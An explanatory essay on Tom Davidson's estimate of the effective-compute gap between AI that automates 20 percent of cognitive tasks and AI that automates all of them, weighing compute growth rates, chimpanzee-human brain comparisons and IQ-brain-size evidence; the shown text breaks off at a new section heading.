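# Estimating the effective FLOP gap between 20 percent and full task automation

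## What the effective FLOP gap measures

The effective FLOP gap is the factor by which the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, must grow to get from AI that can do a fifth of human cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a chip performs. Tom Davidson defined the gap in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His best guess was a factor of about 10,000, though he found anything from 10 to 100 million plausible.

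Davidson wanted to estimate takeoff speed, the time between AI that matters a great deal to the economy and AI that can do all the cognitive work of a human professional. He built on Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, which used analogies with brains and trends in machine learning to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. Transformative AI is a milestone close to AGI, which here means an AI, or a collection of AIs, that can readily perform virtually all cognitive tasks. Davidson added a lower threshold for a weaker AI to Cotra's single threshold, and the effective FLOP gap is the distance between the two.

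### Effective compute

Training compute is the total number of operations that chips perform while training a model. The totals are so large that researchers compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. The largest run that Davidson knew of in mid-2022 used about 3e24 FLOP, which is a 3 followed by 24 zeros.

Raw FLOP totals from different years are hard to compare because better algorithms let a developer in 2025 get more out of each operation than a developer in 2020 did. Davidson therefore counts in "2020-FLOP", the number of operations a developer would have needed to train an equally capable system with 2020 algorithms. This effective compute is the product of the money spent on the training run, the FLOP per dollar, and a software multiplier for gains in algorithmic efficiency since 2020.

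Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* puts the rental price of an Nvidia A100 chip at about $1 an hour and its speed at about 1e14 operations a second, which comes to 3.6e17 FLOP per dollar. A developer who spends $10 million on a training run gets 3.6e24 FLOP. If its algorithms are ten times as efficient as those of 2020, the run amounts to 3.6e25 2020-FLOP. Suppose a later developer spends ten times as much, on chips that give twice as many FLOP per dollar, with algorithms five times as efficient as the first developer's. Effective compute rises by a factor of 10 × 2 × 5 = 100, or 2 OOMs. It makes no difference to the gap which factor supplied the growth.

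That last step assumes that better software reduces the compute needed for weak and strong AI by the same proportion, and there is some evidence that it doesn't. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to Anson Ho in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. By those figures, the compute ratio between the two performance levels is about four times smaller (0.6 OOM) for the Transformer than for the LSTM. If improvements of this kind continue, the gap in actual chips will be narrower than the gap in 2020-FLOP. But the experiments stopped at around 1e18 FLOP, far below any frontier training run, so I would treat this as a reason to doubt the unit, not as a correction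 to apply.

### Which tasks count

Davidson uses "cognitive task" to mean any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes nearly all office work and much manual work. For example, a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts, but turning the wrench does not. Davidson means small tasks, the lowest-level pieces of a job, so that an AI either can or can't do each one.

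Each task has a weight, equal to the money people earned in 2020 while doing it, divided by everything people earned that year. Someone on $40 an hour who spends five hours a week on email adds $200 a week to the earnings counted for email. "20 percent of cognitive tasks" means tasks that brought in 20 percent of earnings, which need not be a fifth of jobs or working hours. The weights stay at their 2020 values because, under automation, people earn less from tasks that machines take over and new tasks appear. Davidson concedes that the percentage will be hard to measure in practice, and that the economy doesn't contain a fixed list of tasks.

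The word "readily" adds two conditions. It must be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and rearrange their workflows so that the AI can perform the task, and they must be able to finish within a year if they make it one of their priorities. The AI does not have to be deployed already. Davidson uses a separate term, "readily automate", for the stronger condition that also requires enough chips to replace every human who does the task. He also sets aside the cost of running the AI. He reasons that rented chips could already match a standard estimate of the human brain's processing rate for about $10 an hour, so an AI able to do a task would probably do it more cheaply than a person.

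Davidson calls the 20 percent starting point fairly arbitrary. Five percent would be too low, because a few isolated successes such as automated driving could account for it. At 50 percent, AI might already be transforming the economy, and much of what he wanted to study would have happened. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of that goes to labour, so 20 percent comes to roughly $10 trillion a year. He thinks this figure is a little high, since many tasks have a physical component. He put AI at the time of writing below 1 percent.

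### The rising tide

Davidson illustrates the gap with a picture from the roboticist Hans Moravec's essay *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). It shows human abilities as a landscape, with places called Arithmetic, Chess, Driving and Science. Max Tegmark drew the map for his book *Life 3.0*. In his caption, which the web page *AI: The Great Flood* reproduces, elevation represents difficulty for computers and sea level represents what computers can do. The sea level rises as AI improves.

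Davidson's version makes the surface area of each place proportional to its economic value in 2020. If we measure altitude in OOMs of effective compute, the gap is how far the sea must rise to go from covering 20 percent of the land to covering all of it.

The gap depends on how much tasks vary in difficulty for AI, not on their average difficulty. If all tasks were very hard but equally so, AI would be of little economic use for a long time and then become able to do all of them at once, so the gap would be zero. If many tasks were easy and some were much harder, the gap would be wide, even if AI could do the easy ones early.

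This also means that evidence from a single task can't settle the width of the gap. We can learn how much extra compute turns a middling Go program into a champion, but not how much more compute legal argument or laboratory planning requires than Go. Davidson therefore treats estimates from within one domain as too low.

The lower end of the gap depends heavily on how many tasks are easy to automate, since AI has to be able to do a fifth of all tasks to reach it. The upper end depends on the hardest tasks, however few there are. A long tail of hard tasks could therefore widen the gap considerably, which makes the "virtually" in "virtually all tasks" more important than it looks.

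### Why the width matters

Davidson's central estimate is about 4 OOMs, with roughly 1 to 8 plausible. In his best-guess scenario, AI that can perform 20 percent of tasks takes 1e32 2020-FLOP to train and AGI takes 1e36. The width matters because it converts into time:

time to cross the gap = gap in OOMs / growth of effective compute in OOMs per year

With a gap of 4 OOMs and growth of 0.5 OOM a year, the crossing takes 8 years. This estimate leaves out any help that AI gives to AI research, which shortened the crossing by a factor of about 2.5 in Davidson's simulations. At the same growth rate, gaps of 1 and 8 OOMs, the ends of his range, would take 2 and 16 years to cross.

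The time needed to cross the gap is not quite proportional to its size, because growth is not constant. Davidson expected growth of about 0.7 OOM a year at first, while developers put a larger share of the world's AI chips into a single training run, and about 0.4 OOM a year once that share could not rise much further. A narrow gap falls mostly within the fast phase, and he estimated that crossing a gap of 2 OOMs would take only two or three years.

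If we hold fixed the compute that AGI requires, a wider gap also makes AGI arrive earlier, even though takeoff is slower. The 20 percent mark comes sooner, so partly capable AI starts bringing in money and speeding up research sooner.

### How fast effective compute grows

Estimates of how fast effective compute grows have risen a lot since 2023. Davidson's interactive model originally used a deliberately cautious rate of about 2.5 times a year, or 0.4 OOM. His slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* put growth over the preceding decade at about 1 OOM a year, with 0.5 from spending, 0.1 from cheaper compute and 0.4 from algorithms. He expected spending to run into limits on budgets and chips. He also followed Cotra in assuming that the algorithms relevant to AGI double in efficiency only every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular domains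 gave one to two years.

A 2025 update of the model replaced these assumptions with trends from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps records of training runs. Physical compute was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 3, so the update used a combined rate of roughly 12 times a year, or 1.1 OOM.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, with a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x. Training costs are rising 3.5x a year, and chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that compute grows about 5.2x a year, which is consistent with the dashboard's estimate.

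The dashboard has no figure for algorithmic progress, and other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, from a 2024 study. Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. His figure includes better training data and post-training, the further training a model gets after its first pass through large amounts of text. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on one capability scale and got rates higher than earlier work, though broadly consistent with it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figure, 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It measures how fast the least training compute used to reach a given capability falls. I suspect this overstates progress at the frontier, because developers who follow a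 leader can train on the leader's outputs.

The table applies each rate to a gap of 4 OOMs, holding the rate constant and leaving out AI assistance and any ceiling on spending. The results illustrate how sensitive the answer is to the rate and are not forecasts.

| Assumed growth of effective compute | Times per year | OOMs per year | Years to cross 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's original model | 2.5 | 0.4 | 10 |
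| 2025 update | 12 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Epoch AI's compute trend, software at 2× (Ho's low end) | 10 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Same, software at 10× (Ho's best guess) | 50 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Same, software at 50× (Ho's high end) | 250 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Multiplying the two rates assumes that they are independent, which may not be true. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a later rebalancing of model size against data, though it relies on extrapolated evidence. Both changes help more at larger scale, so if developers stopped enlarging their training runs, much of the measured software progress might stop too.

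Uncertainty about software progress also makes it hard to place current systems on Davidson's scale. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a 2025 xAI model, took about 5e26 FLOP, the most of any run it then knew of. If software improved threefold a year for five years, that run would equal about 1e29 2020-FLOP. At tenfold a year, it would equal 5e31, half the 1e32 that Davidson assigned to the 20 percent mark. The two results differ by 2.6 OOMs, more than half his central gap.

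### From brain size or model size to training compute

Some of the evidence for the width of the gap comes from comparisons between brains, or between models of different sizes. These comparisons need a rule for converting size into training compute, and Davidson uses two rules that give different results.

Chinchilla scaling, named after a 2022 DeepMind language model, is the finding that developers get the most from a training budget when the amount of data grows in proportion to model size. A model twice as large should see twice as many examples, and each example takes twice as much computation to process, so training compute goes up fourfold. In general, training compute rises with the square of model size, so a model 10 times larger takes about 100 times more compute, or 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

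The other rule starts from lifetime-learning compute, the total computation a brain performs while it grows up and learns, which is its processing rate multiplied by the length of that period. At Davidson's figure of 1e15 FLOP per second, 30 years of learning takes about 1e24 FLOP. A person with a larger brain does not get a longer childhood or more experience to learn from, so a brain 10 times larger would use only 10 times the compute, or 1 OOM. If the species being compared also differ in how long they spend learning, the compute ratio is multiplied by the ratio of their learning times.

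A given difference in size produces a gap twice as wide, in orders of magnitude, under Chinchilla scaling as under lifetime learning with equal childhoods. Davidson doesn't claim to know which is the better guide. The brain's way of learning may gain more from added size than our training methods do, which would make the lifetime figure too optimistic for AI. But AI developers can choose the best mix of size and data, while a brain can't take in more data as it gets bigger, which could make the lifetime figure too pessimistic.

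## The comparison of chimpanzee and human brains

Chimpanzee and human brains have much the same design, but the human brain is about three times as large. If the chimpanzee stands for AI that can automate 20 percent of tasks and the human stands for AGI, the difference between their brains gives a rough idea of the compute gap between the two AI systems. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gets a gap of 1 to 2 OOMs this way. With a rat in place of the chimpanzee, he gets 4 to 6 OOMs.

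### From brains to compute

Davidson claims that a human brain performs about 3 times as many operations per second as a chimpanzee brain. He takes the ratio of neurons from a Wikipedia list of animals, and the ratio of synapses (the connections between neurons) from a chart in a paper on primate brains. He thinks synapses are the better guide to how much computation a brain does. He then guesses that better "software" gives humans another factor of 3, meaning that a human brain gets more out of each operation. Multiplying the two gives about 10.

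Under Chinchilla scaling, that factor of 10 becomes 2 OOMs of training compute. For the lifetime-learning version, Davidson assumes that chimpanzees and humans spend about the same time learning, so humans use 3 times as much compute over that period. He raises this to 10 to allow for better learning software, which gives a gap of 1 OOM.

The 2-OOM figure depends on what kind of software gain humans have over chimpanzees. Davidson counts the gain as extra brain size, so Chinchilla scaling squares it. That makes sense if the gain lets a brain do more with each operation while it thinks, since a developer without that gain would need a larger model. But if the gain lets a brain learn more from the same experience, it should count only once. The ratio is then 27 (3 × 3 for size and 3 for software), and the gap is 1.4 OOMs.

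### How sure is the factor of 3?

Commonly cited totals for the whole brain are 28 billion neurons for a chimpanzee and 86 billion for a human, which also gives a factor of 3. This is weak confirmation, because Davidson's list probably draws on the same counts. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains by volume, according to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a written review of Davidson's report, gives 16.3 billion neurons for the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and 7.5 to 9 billion for the other great apes, a factor of only about 2.

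Changing the measure makes little difference to the gap. If we keep Davidson's factor of 3 for software and use size ratios of 2 and 4, Chinchilla scaling gives 1.6 and 2.2 OOMs, and lifetime learning gives 0.8 and 1.1.

The comparison also avoids a large uncertainty that affects most attempts to measure brains in FLOP. Open Philanthropy's investigation of the brain's computing power assumes 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 firings per neuron per second, and 1 to 100 FLOP to model each signal crossing a synapse. This gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second, a range of 4 OOMs. If firing rates and the FLOP per signal are about the same in chimpanzees and humans, they cancel when we divide one brain's FLOP by the other's, and only the ratio of synapses remains.

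Neuron counts are a less reliable guide to cognitive ability when the species are distantly related. An African elephant has about 250 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a human, but most people would not conclude that elephants are better at cognitive work.

### How much of the difference is software?

The factor of 3 for software is a guess, and it matters more than the neuron count. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is in the algorithms. He argues that if making the brain of Australopithecus, an early relative of ours, four times larger had been enough to produce a human, evolution would have done so much sooner, because organ size can change quickly under strong selection. The change took about five million years.

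If he is right, Davidson's even split between size and software understates the software part. With a software factor of 10, the Chinchilla calculation gives 3 OOMs instead of 2, and with a factor of 100 it gives 5. A factor of 100 is as much a guess as a factor of 3, so the chimpanzee comparison can't show that the gap is narrow unless we have another reason to think the software improvement was small.

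Yudkowsky used the comparison to argue for a fast takeoff. Evolution got from Australopithecus to modern humans without a hundredfold increase in brain size, so large gains in intelligence don't always need exponentially more hardware. His argument is compatible with a wide gap in effective compute, because researchers who found the right algorithms quickly could cross several orders of magnitude on roughly the chips they already had.

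He also argues that better algorithms made larger brains more worthwhile. A household that already has all the light it wants will spend less on lighting when bulbs become more efficient. Similarly, if our ancestors had already been as clever as was useful to them, better algorithms would have led to smaller brains, because brains use a lot of energy (about 20 percent of the body's total in humans). Brains grew instead, so extra size must still have been worth the energy.

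Yudkowsky admits that this is very little evidence of how large the returns to brain size are. Large heads make childbirth difficult, which may have stopped brains from growing further whatever the benefits. But Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, so head size was probably not a hard limit. He concludes that the return on hardware changes whenever the algorithms improve, and that nobody can calculate a fixed amount of hardware at which human-level AI becomes possible. The comparison of Transformers with LSTMs raised the same doubt about Davidson's single software multiplier.

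### Do larger brains learn for longer?

Davidson's lifetime-learning estimate assumes that chimpanzees and humans spend the same time learning. The written review offers some evidence that they don't. Its author compares the ages at which animals reach Piaget's stage 4 object permanence, when an infant will search for something it has seen someone hide. The ages come from Gómez's *Apes, Monkeys, Children and the Growth of Mind* (2004).

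| Species | Neurons in the cortex | Age at stage 4 | Weeks per billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 250 million | 2 weeks | 8 |
| Dog | 500 million | 2 weeks | 4 |
| Monkeys | 500 million to 3 billion | 1 to 2 months | 6 |
| Great apes other than humans | 7.5 to 9 billion | 5 months | 2.5 |
| Humans | 16.3 billion | 8 months | 2 |

The reviewer describes this as close to a constant two weeks per billion neurons. That fits the apes and humans, but the figure for cats is four times as high. From cats to humans, the number of neurons rises about 65-fold and the age about 17-fold, so learning time seems to grow as roughly the 0.7 power of the neuron count. The step from great apes to humans also fits this, with about twice the neurons and 1.6 times the age.

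If total learning time follows the same rule, the compute a brain uses while it learns grows as roughly the 1.7 power of its size. This is closer to Chinchilla scaling, where the power is 2, than to lifetime learning with equal childhoods, where it is 1. The correction is small for chimpanzees, since multiplying Davidson's factor of 10 by 1.6 for the longer human childhood raises his lower estimate from 1 OOM to 1.2.

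The table is thin evidence, though. It has five rows and uses one milestone, which humans reach before their first birthday, long before they have learned most of what they will know. Larger animals also tend to develop later in other ways, such as becoming strong enough to search for hidden objects. Puppies open their eyes at around two weeks, so the dog entry looks too early. The reviewer also knew of no evidence that the pattern holds within a species, which matters when we compare people with different brain sizes.

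### Rats and monkeys

Davidson estimates that a human brain has about 100 times as many synapses as a rat brain. He multiplies this by 10 for software, three times the factor he used for chimpanzees, and gets a difference of 3 OOMs. Chinchilla scaling doubles this to 6 OOMs. For lifetime learning, he instead adds 1.5 OOMs to the 3, assuming that human childhood is about 30 times longer, and gets 4.5. He rounds the range to 4 to 6 OOMs.

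The assumption about childhood is close to the pattern in the object-permanence table, since 100 to the power of 0.7 is about 25. Davidson therefore allows for longer learning when he compares humans with rats but not with chimpanzees.

He defends the rat comparison by saying it is "not crazy" to think rats could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it. He finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible but doesn't say why. One reason is that paid cognitive work nearly always involves language, or at least following instructions, and we know of no rat-sized brain that can do either well enough for such work.

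We need not choose only between these two animals. We could also put a monkey at the 20 percent mark. According to the table above, humans have 5 to 33 times as many cortical neurons as monkeys. Under Chinchilla scaling, this implies a gap of 1.5 to 3 OOMs, or 2 to 3.5 if we count a software factor of 3 once. In the full report, Davidson says that the animal evidence makes gaps as low as 1 OOM more plausible and weakly suggests a best guess of about 3, which falls inside this range. The estimate depends mostly on which animal we think could do a fifth of the work, and we can't determine that from neuron counts.

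### Is a chimpanzee at 20 percent?

Davidson's chimpanzee estimate holds if you think that going from chimpanzee to human is enough to cross the gap. Taken literally, the comparison starts far below 20 percent, because a chimpanzee can't answer email, keep accounts or diagnose a leaking pipe, and tasks like these make up most of what people earn money for. If chimpanzees are at about zero, the step from chimpanzee to human is longer than the one from 20 percent to 100 percent, so the true gap would be smaller than 1 to 2 OOMs.

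The human end has the opposite problem, because one person learns an occupation or two in a lifetime, whereas AGI has to cover them all. AGI can be a collection of systems, so we could imagine one human-sized learner for each occupation. But the people who do the hardest jobs aren't average learners, and a single system that had to know every job would need more than one lifetime's experience. Either would make the gap wider than the comparison suggests.

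Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more serious doubt in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* reproduces the main passage. Christiano points out that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, the abilities that gave humans their huge advantage. The skills it did select for overlap a little with these, or else humans would never have evolved. But they differ enough that we shouldn't be surprised if "simple changes to chimps" would make them much better at such things. A chimpanzee's abilities are therefore poor evidence of what a brain of that size could do if it were optimised for useful work.

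AI developers optimise for useful work at every stage. Christiano therefore expects AI to become economically valuable well before it reaches human level, even if the animals just below us in intelligence can do little office work. On this view, the 20 percent mark lies further down the scale than the chimpanzee, so the effective FLOP gap is wider than 1 to 2 OOMs.

The rat comparison already includes Christiano's correction, because Davidson imagines rats that evolution has selected for our kind of work. He does not do the same for the chimpanzee. If he did, a chimpanzee-sized brain might do well over 20 percent of tasks, and he would have to use a smaller animal to estimate the 20 percent point. Most of the difference between his two estimates comes from this choice, so the result depends more on whether Christiano is right than on any of the biology.

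*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* defines a simple change as one that about 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for the beginnings of culture could produce. That is a small fraction of the time since humans and chimpanzees split. The post also proposes a thought experiment in which we breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation until they build one. If Christiano is right, their progress would be much smoother than ours, with many generations of moderately useful monkeys. The author leans slightly towards expecting their progress to be about as abrupt as ours. The experiment would settle the question, but nobody can run it, and I don't see a strong argument for either answer.

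### Language and accumulated culture

The comparison also fails if something other than the individual brain explains why humans do so much more than chimpanzees. There are more humans, and each generation starts from what earlier ones worked out. Yudkowsky compares the problem to an investment portfolio with a known total return, where crediting more of the return to one asset leaves less for the others. The more we credit writing and a large population for humans having nuclear weapons, the less we can credit larger brains.

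Yudkowsky discusses this argument at length to find out whether the gains that separate us from chimpanzees could happen again. One objection is that a species crosses the threshold of being able to accumulate knowledge only once, so we shouldn't expect AI to make a similar jump by going beyond us. He replies that humans may be only slightly past the threshold. We can't copy a skill from one head to another or make a thousand copies of Einstein, and an AI might be able to do both. He also notes that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, which is odd if most of the benefit comes at the start.

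He also doesn't think that communication explains everything. In his example, chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra, even in a million years. A species needs both the brain and the culture, so their contributions can't be neatly separated.

I think the role of culture makes the chimpanzee a poor model of weak AI for estimating the width of the gap. People 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours and could have done almost none of the tasks that people were paid for in 2020. Their descendants can do those tasks because someone teaches them. Humans' extra brain tissue relative to chimpanzees seems to matter mainly because it lets a person learn what others already know.

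An AI that learns from text has access to this accumulated knowledge from the beginning, even when it is too weak to use most of it. So the step from chimpanzee to human may largely reflect the compute needed to become able to learn from a culture. Language models could take that step long before they do 20 percent of cognitive work, in which case we could learn little from the chimpanzee comparison about the compute needed afterwards. Alternatively, the ability to use culture well might separate an AI that does 20 percent of tasks from one that does all of them. We have only one example of the transition in primates, which isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart.

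### One architecture or two

According to the written review, if we grew primate brains larger and larger, the sizes at which they overtook humans at different tasks would nearly all fall within a factor of 2 of each other, because all primates share a very similar cognitive architecture. Tasks that are hard for a chimpanzee are mostly hard for us too. Under the two conversion rules, a factor of 2 in size is only 0.3 to 0.6 OOM.

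AI has a different architecture from the human brain, and different strengths and weaknesses. A chess engine can beat every human player but can't read a contract. I therefore expect AI to become useful in many areas long before it surpasses people in all of them, which would mean a wide gap between 20 percent and full automation.

The reviewer doesn't regard the objection as conclusive. An AI's strengths in some areas could make up for its weaknesses in others, much as people make up for being slower than cheetahs by being clever. That could bring full automation forward. Even so, the reviewer treats the animal evidence as a lower bound on the gap, and possibly a very loose one. We are "basically just guessing" whether a brain like a chimpanzee's or a mouse's could do economically useful work under the right conditions.

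Davidson accepts part of this. He says that the chimpanzee and rat comparisons both ignore AI's comparative advantage at some tasks, so both underestimate the gap. But in his published summary, he also argues that a gap much above 5 OOMs is in tension with how ability scales with brain size in humans and chimpanzees. Because the chimpanzee comparison leaves out one of the main reasons the gap might be wide, it is only weak evidence against a wide gap. At most, it suggests that general ability rises quickly with compute, and that if the gap is wide, it is because some tasks are much harder for AI than others.

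## The spread of human ability converted into compute

People differ a great deal in the cognitive work they can do, although their brains are far more alike than a human's and a chimpanzee's. Davidson uses these differences to make two more estimates of the gap. The first starts from the link between brain size and IQ, and he took most of the reasoning for it from a document by Paul Christiano. The second starts from Go. Players of the game have numerical ratings, and DeepMind published the ratings that AlphaGo Zero reached during training. Both estimates are about 1 OOM, well below his overall estimate of 4 OOMs.

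### From IQ points to training compute

Psychologists scale IQ scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, is 15 points. About two-thirds of people therefore score between 85 and 115.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson concludes after a few hours of research that a 10 percent larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points, though the published summary uses 5. He assumes that a brain's processing rate rises in proportion to its volume, and that making an AI model 10 percent larger helps it as much as a 10 percent larger brain helps a person.

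A tenfold increase in size contains ln 10 / ln 1.1 = 24.2 compounding steps of 10 percent. At 4.5 IQ points a step, that makes 109 points, which Davidson rounds to 110, the distance from IQ 45 to IQ 155. He judges that an AI at IQ 45 could do less than 20 percent of economic tasks and one at IQ 155 could do about all of them, so a tenfold increase in size would cross the gap. Under Chinchilla scaling, that increase requires 2 OOMs more training compute.

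Davidson then tries two changes, each of which halves the result. Switching to the lifetime-learning rule gives 1 OOM instead of 2. Narrowing the range to IQ 70 to 125 leaves 55 points, or 12.2 steps, which takes a brain 3.2 times larger.

| IQ range | Points per 10 percent | Increase in size | Gap, Chinchilla | Gap, lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 155 | 4.5 | 10× | 2.0 OOMs | 1.0 |
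| 45 to 155 | 5 | 8× | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 70 to 125 | 4.5 | 3.2× | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 70 to 125 | 5 | 2.9× | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The upper end of the narrower range is hard to defend. About one person in 20 scores above 125, and some paid work is difficult even for them. Only about one in 8,000 scores above 155, which is closer to what "virtually all tasks" requires. The 0.5 OOM figure therefore looks too low even if the 4.5-point figure is right.

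### How strong is the link?

The number of IQ points per 10 percent difference in brain volume depends on how much brain volume varies between people and how strongly it correlates with IQ. If the correlation is r, people whose brain volume is one standard deviation above the mean have IQs that average r × 15 points above the mean.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* repeats the calculation with a correlation of 0.3 and a brain-volume SD of 12 percent. This gives 4.5 IQ points for a brain 12 percent larger, or 3.8 for one 10 percent larger. Matching Davidson's figure would take a correlation of 0.36 with that SD, or 0.3 with an SD of 10 percent.

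Estimates of the correlation between brain volume and IQ have fallen since researchers began scanning brains. The first such study reported 0.51 among only 20 healthy men. A 2005 meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found 0.33 across 1,530 people. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues got 0.24 from 6,778 people in 2015. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, got 0.24 again from an expanded set of 194 samples with more than 26,000 people. They also reran the analysis with hundreds of combinations of reasonable choices about which studies to include and how to pool them. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three-quarters were no higher than 0.26. Two of their larger samples, from a British health study of volunteers called UK Biobank, had correlations of 0.21 for 3,900 men and 0.26 for 4,192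 women.

The 0.24 correlation may be too high, because studies that found stronger links were more likely to reach a journal. It may also be too low, because a short or poor test measures intelligence with error, which weakens the correlation. Among healthy people, Pietschnig and colleagues found 0.31 for the best tests and 0.19 for good ones. Samples of university students also vary less in IQ than the population does, and when Pietschnig and colleagues corrected for this kind of restriction, their estimate for healthy people rose from 0.24 to 0.29. Gignac and Bates had reanalyzed some of the same studies and argued for about 0.40 with very good tests.

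### Does a larger brain cause a higher IQ?

Davidson needs the causal effect of brain size on ability, because a developer who enlarges a model changes little besides its size. The correlation between brain size and ability overstates that effect if, for example, prosperous families have children with both larger brains and better schooling.

Comparing siblings removes most differences of this kind. Lee, McGue and colleagues used scans of 1,022 people from the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-imaging study, and found that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher. The correlation within families was 0.18 after correcting for measurement error. Earlier sibling studies had found no such tendency, but each had fewer than 100 participants.

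Genetic evidence also points towards a causal effect of brain size on IQ. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci*, found a genetic correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence, which means that the variants affecting each partly overlap. Lee and Morris (2025) explain how to infer the direction of cause from such data. If brain size affects IQ, any variant that enlarges the brain should also raise IQ, while a variant that raises IQ need not do so through brain size. The 24 variants with the strongest links to brain volume all affected IQ in the same direction, but only 151 (62 percent) of the 243 variants with strong links to IQ affected brain volume in the same direction.

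Lee and Morris conclude that the link is probably causal, but note that larger studies have weakened the 24-out-of-24 pattern. They suspect that volume is a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions. That would make the conversion into compute less certain, because nobody knows how the true cause grows with total processing.

Sibling studies also don't remove the bias from harmful mutations, because siblings inherit different ones. Redwood Research points out that these mutations may shrink the brain and, for unrelated reasons, make it work less well. Ageing has the same two effects in samples with a wide range of ages.

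The table shows how much the correlation matters, assuming a brain-volume SD of 12 percent and Davidson's IQ range of 45 to 155.

| Correlation | Basis | Points per 10 percent | Gap, Chinchilla | Gap, lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lowest result in the 2022 analysis | 1.3 | 7.2 OOMs | 3.6 |
| 0.18 | Siblings | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.24 | 2022 meta-analysis | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.31 | Best tests, healthy people | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
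| 0.37 | Highest result in the 2022 analysis | 4.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Davidson's figure of 4.5 points is close to the bottom row. The gap is 1.5 times as wide as his with the 2022 meta-analysis, and twice as wide with the sibling figure. The top row is an extreme case, but it shows that a weak correlation widens the gap, because each step in size then adds less ability.

Neuron counts have the opposite effect. In a 1997 study of 94 human brains, larger brains had fewer neurons per unit of volume, so a brain with 10 percent more neurons would be about 13 percent larger. If processing depends on neurons, Davidson calculates that 10 percent more processing adds 5.8 points, but he leaves this out to be cautious. Redwood Research considers the possibility that larger brains have disproportionately more synapses. A larger brain would then do more extra processing than its volume suggests, which would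 lower the return on each OOM of compute.

### Brains that nobody has

Almost every adult's brain is within about 30 percent of the average size. For Davidson's calculation to span IQ 45 to 155, a brain at the low end would have to be about a third of the average size, roughly as big as a chimpanzee's, and one at the high end more than three times the average. No person has a brain of either size, so nearly all of the tenfold range lies outside the data.

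The result depends on how IQ changes with brain size far from the average. Davidson assumes that each 10 percent increase in brain size adds the same number of points, whatever the starting size. An alternative is that each extra tenth of an *average* brain adds 4.5 points. For a brain 30 percent above average, the two assumptions predict gains of 12.4 and 13.5 points, and IQ varies too much for other reasons for any study of people to tell them apart. Yet under the second assumption, a fall of 55 points would require removing 122 percent of the brain. Although this is impossible, it shows how little the data constrain the curve at the sizes the calculation needs.

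People with very different IQs have brains of similar size. With a correlation of 0.24 between IQ and brain size, someone with an IQ of 45 has a brain about 11 percent smaller than average, and someone with an IQ of 155 has one about 11 percent larger. The larger brain is only 1.24 times the size of the smaller, a difference of 0.1 OOM of compute under lifetime learning and 0.2 under Chinchilla scaling. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a more direct version of the brain-size argument, in which the gap looks very small because people of low ability can do 20 percent of jobs and their brains differ from those of clever people by less than 1 OOM.

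Brain volume accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in IQ, so most of the difference between two people has other causes. Comparing their actual brain sizes attributes the whole difference to size, which makes compute look far too powerful. Davidson instead calculates how large a brain would have to be for size alone to make up the difference, which is closer to the situation of a developer who can only add compute. This calculation is better, but unlike the direct comparison, it relies on the extrapolation.

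Redwood Research estimates a slope of 3 to 6 SDs of IQ per OOM of training compute from brain size, but only about 1 SD per OOM from the exam and contest scores of successive language models. It gives the language model estimate more weight. Davidson's range of 110 IQ points is 7.3 SDs, so it would take about 7 OOMs at 1 SD per OOM. Exam scores and IQ are different measures, but the two estimates differ enough to suggest that today's training methods gain much less from compute than brains seem to gain from size.

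### Chinchilla scaling between people

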